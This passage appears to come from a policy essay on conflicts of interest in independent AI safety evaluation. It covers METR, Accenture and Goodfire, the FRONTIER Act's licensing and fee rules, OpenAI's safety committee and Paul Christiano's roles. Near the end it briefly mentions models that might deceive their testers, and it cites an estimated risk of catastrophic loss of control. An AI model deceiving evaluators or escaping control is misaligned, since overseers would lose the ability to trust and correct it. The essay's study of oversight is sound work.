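METR has also examined Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. METR still said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. An assessor can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion about a developer it depends on for access, but readers had to take much of this conclusion on trust.

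Anthropic turned to the consulting firm Accenture for a broader programme of evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are setting up a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models. A finding that Claude was unsafe could damage that business, even if the evaluators owned no shares in Anthropic and never met Accenture's sales staff.

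Goodfire is in a similarly awkward position because its findings are meant to help OpenAI improve its models, which makes it partly a supplier. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But section 208 applies even to government advisers who are still negotiating for a job with a company, and an assessor in talks to sell itself to a developer has at least as strong a reason to please that developer.

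### Who would license the checkers

A bill before Congress would replace such private arrangements with federal rules. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require two kinds of outside check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, perhaps five companies now, would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

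The Commerce Department would license the verification organizations. Financial auditors are a useful comparison because they have worked under detailed conflict-of-interest rules for decades. The last column of the table combines US law with the international code of ethics for accountants.

| | Annual auditor in the bill | Licensed organization in the bill | Auditor of a listed company's accounts |
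|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Must show independence from the AI industry; regulations would set the details | No direct holding, however small, by the firm or the audit team |
| Fees | Payment may not depend on the results | Must report its funding; the bill sets no cap | More than 15% from one client calls for safeguards and, after five years, normally resignation |
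| Side services | No express rule | Regulations would decide | US law bans several, such as bookkeeping |
| Cooling-off period | None | Regulations would decide | One year before a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client |

The shareholding rule for annual auditors bars an auditing firm from owning even one share in the developer. But the rule refers only to the developer and the auditing firm, so an employee of the firm could apparently own a million dollars of the developer's stock. The report would have to disclose that conflict, but the auditor would not necessarily have to remove it. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that Stosz and others proposed in 2025, under which anyone who holds direct equity in a developer, or has an immediate family member who does, must withdraw from evaluating it.

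A cooling-off period would matter more in AI than in accounting, because the professions of AI evaluation and development overlap so much. Balesni, for example, worked at Apollo before joining OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends and ideas about which risks are serious. A one-year period would deal with the most obvious cases, such as an engineer who leaves a developer and immediately evaluates a model she helped to build. It would do little about friendships, and a longer period might leave too few people to carry out evaluations.

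The bill leaves most conflict rules for the licensed organizations to regulations, but it gives assessors more power than OpenAI's agreements do. A developer would have to provide unredacted records, systems and access to personnel when the assessor reasonably needed them. At least every six months, the assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The report would have to include any material limits on access, and officials could ask the department to review a redaction that seemed too broad. But the bill does not protect employees from being dismissed for talking to an assessor.

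An organization would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the flaw and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives organizations a good reason not to go easy on their clients. But the bill also makes licensed organizations immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent. The department could form expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but the clause that provides for them doesn't specify who may sit on them. A developer's employee on such a panel could help to remove a strict assessor, which would protect the company more effectively than disputing one report.

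California and Illinois have each adopted one half of this design. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organizations seek official designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but it does not require developers to hire them, so developers could ignore well-qualified assessors. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by people who are competent and financially independent. Its law names no authority to approve the auditors, so each developer could end up choosing the firm it likes best.

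A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This has some merit while the field is young. Kalkar and colleagues concede that the standards and institutions for judging evaluators' competence do not yet exist, so a licence issued now might certify very little. But they also report that the draft would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A single evaluator could then decide whether the government may act, and no licensing office would have checked that evaluator's independence beforehand or could disqualify it afterwards.

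### Fifteen per cent of very few clients

An assessor that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to please that developer. The international code for accountants limits this kind of dependence. If one listed client supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five such years, the firm must normally resign.

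A firm whose clients all pay the same fee needs at least seven of them to keep each client's share under the 15 per cent cap. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has about five companies. A specialist assessor that worked for all five at equal fees and had no other income would get 20 per cent from each, so it would break the cap even with a monopoly. Competition makes the problem worse, because with five assessors serving one large developer each, every assessor would depend on a single client for all its fees.

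An assessor with a $10 million contract from one developer would need to earn nearly $57 million a year elsewhere to meet the cap. A few specialist groups might raise part of this from governments, charities or smaller companies. A global consulting firm would meet the cap easily, since even a very large evaluation contract would be a tiny part of its revenue. A strict cap would therefore favour firms like Accenture, which are the most likely to sell other services to the same developers. If regulators adopted the cap without banning side services, they might replace one conflict of interest with another that is harder to see.

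The cap also limits only dependence on one client, but dependence on the industry may be the greater worry. An assessor that earned 15 per cent of its income from each of five developers would comply, even though three-quarters of its income would come from developers. If it criticised one of them harshly, the other four might look for a gentler assessor. The bill's test of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" addresses that worry more directly, but it sets no number, so nobody can tell in advance who would pass.

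A client has power over an assessor because it can stop paying. A regulator could let an assessor get a high percentage of its income from one developer for a few years if the developer had to sign a fixed contract that it could neither cancel nor renew. That developer could then no longer reward leniency with more work, although the assessor might still hope for work from other developers.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and stop developers from choosing their assessors. They compare the present market to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating of its securities could go to another. Under their proposal, developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator with no ties to either side would assign and pay the assessors. Neither developers nor assessors could help govern the fund. Assessors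 could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law stops auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

This is the best answer to fee dependence, because a developer could no longer take its business elsewhere. It also avoids the arithmetic of the cap, since all the money comes from one fund. Assessors would depend on the administrator instead, so someone would have to check that it did not reward reports that caused little trouble. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and an outside auditor to check its accounts every year. They work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which would receive a steady income from a compulsory fund. That interest doesn't invalidate the objection to letting companies choose their own assessors, but a legislature should probably get its cost estimate from someone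 else.

A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board relies on the company for more once that money is spent.

### OpenAI's safety committee since 2024

The Accord's last layer, an independent board committee, is older than the Accord. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 under four of its directors: board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. As chief executive, Altman was responsible for the products the committee was supposed to question. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff also sat on the committee.

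In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee that could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined D'Angelo and Seligman.

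Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict, because the committee could now overrule a decision to release a model without the main advocate for release present. But "independent" meant independent of management, and the members were still directors with a duty to the organisation whose models they reviewed. Some also had other ties to the industry. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose Poe service sold access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, so a delayed release could affect his company.

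Such a committee can make sure that executives act on an unfavorable report, but it cannot replace the outside assessor, because a finding that OpenAI had been careless for years under the committee's supervision would embarrass its members too.

### Paul Christiano's two posts

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within NIST. He is recused there from matters involving OpenAI.

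In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he hopes to strengthen safety oversight from inside. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He says outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

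OpenAI's committee gains a member who understands the models and is willing to say publicly that the company is not doing enough. The government keeps an adviser it would struggle to replace. Thompson's point about motives still applies, because the rules should work equally well for a successor with worse motives.

Christiano should at least recuse himself from OpenAI's own matters. Under Section 208, an organisation's financial interests count as those of anyone on its board, and the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's business. If he is a special government employee, the law would therefore bar him from taking part in a decision on an OpenAI model even if he owned no shares.

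Whether it would keep Christiano away from a rival's model is uncertain, as it was for a Google employee in the review of Microsoft. If he urged CAISI to treat a capability of a new Google model as dangerous, Google could not tell whether he feared loss of control or wanted to help OpenAI.

Access to rivals' confidential information is a stronger reason for a wider recusal. CAISI may learn what an OpenAI rival's unreleased model can do and when the rival plans to launch it. Christiano, like the industry members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, could not forget this when OpenAI's committee next discussed whether to delay a release. Rivals who worried about this might also share less with CAISI, whose work depends a good deal on their cooperation.

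The objection to a wider recusal is that the government would lose far more of Christiano's work. If CAISI divided its testing equally among five leading developers, withdrawing from OpenAI's models would take him off a fifth of that work, and withdrawing from its competitors' models as well would take him off all of it. With an expert this scarce, it is fair to ask, as Vermeule does, whether avoiding the conflict would leave things better overall.

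It probably would, because CAISI needs Christiano's general knowledge more than his judgment on a particular Google model. He could help design evaluations that apply to every developer and explain how a model might deceive its testers, as long as he did not see a rival's confidential results or help interpret them. Under the "special or distinct effect" test, he would also withdraw from discussing any threshold that affected only OpenAI's next model.

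Christiano would also need to recuse himself at OpenAI when the committee considers how to respond to a CAISI test or whether to give CAISI access to a new model. Otherwise, he would be advising one side of a negotiation while holding a post on the other. His recusal at CAISI cannot protect CAISI in those discussions, because they take place at OpenAI. If the government finds that it does need his view of individual models, he should give up one of the posts.
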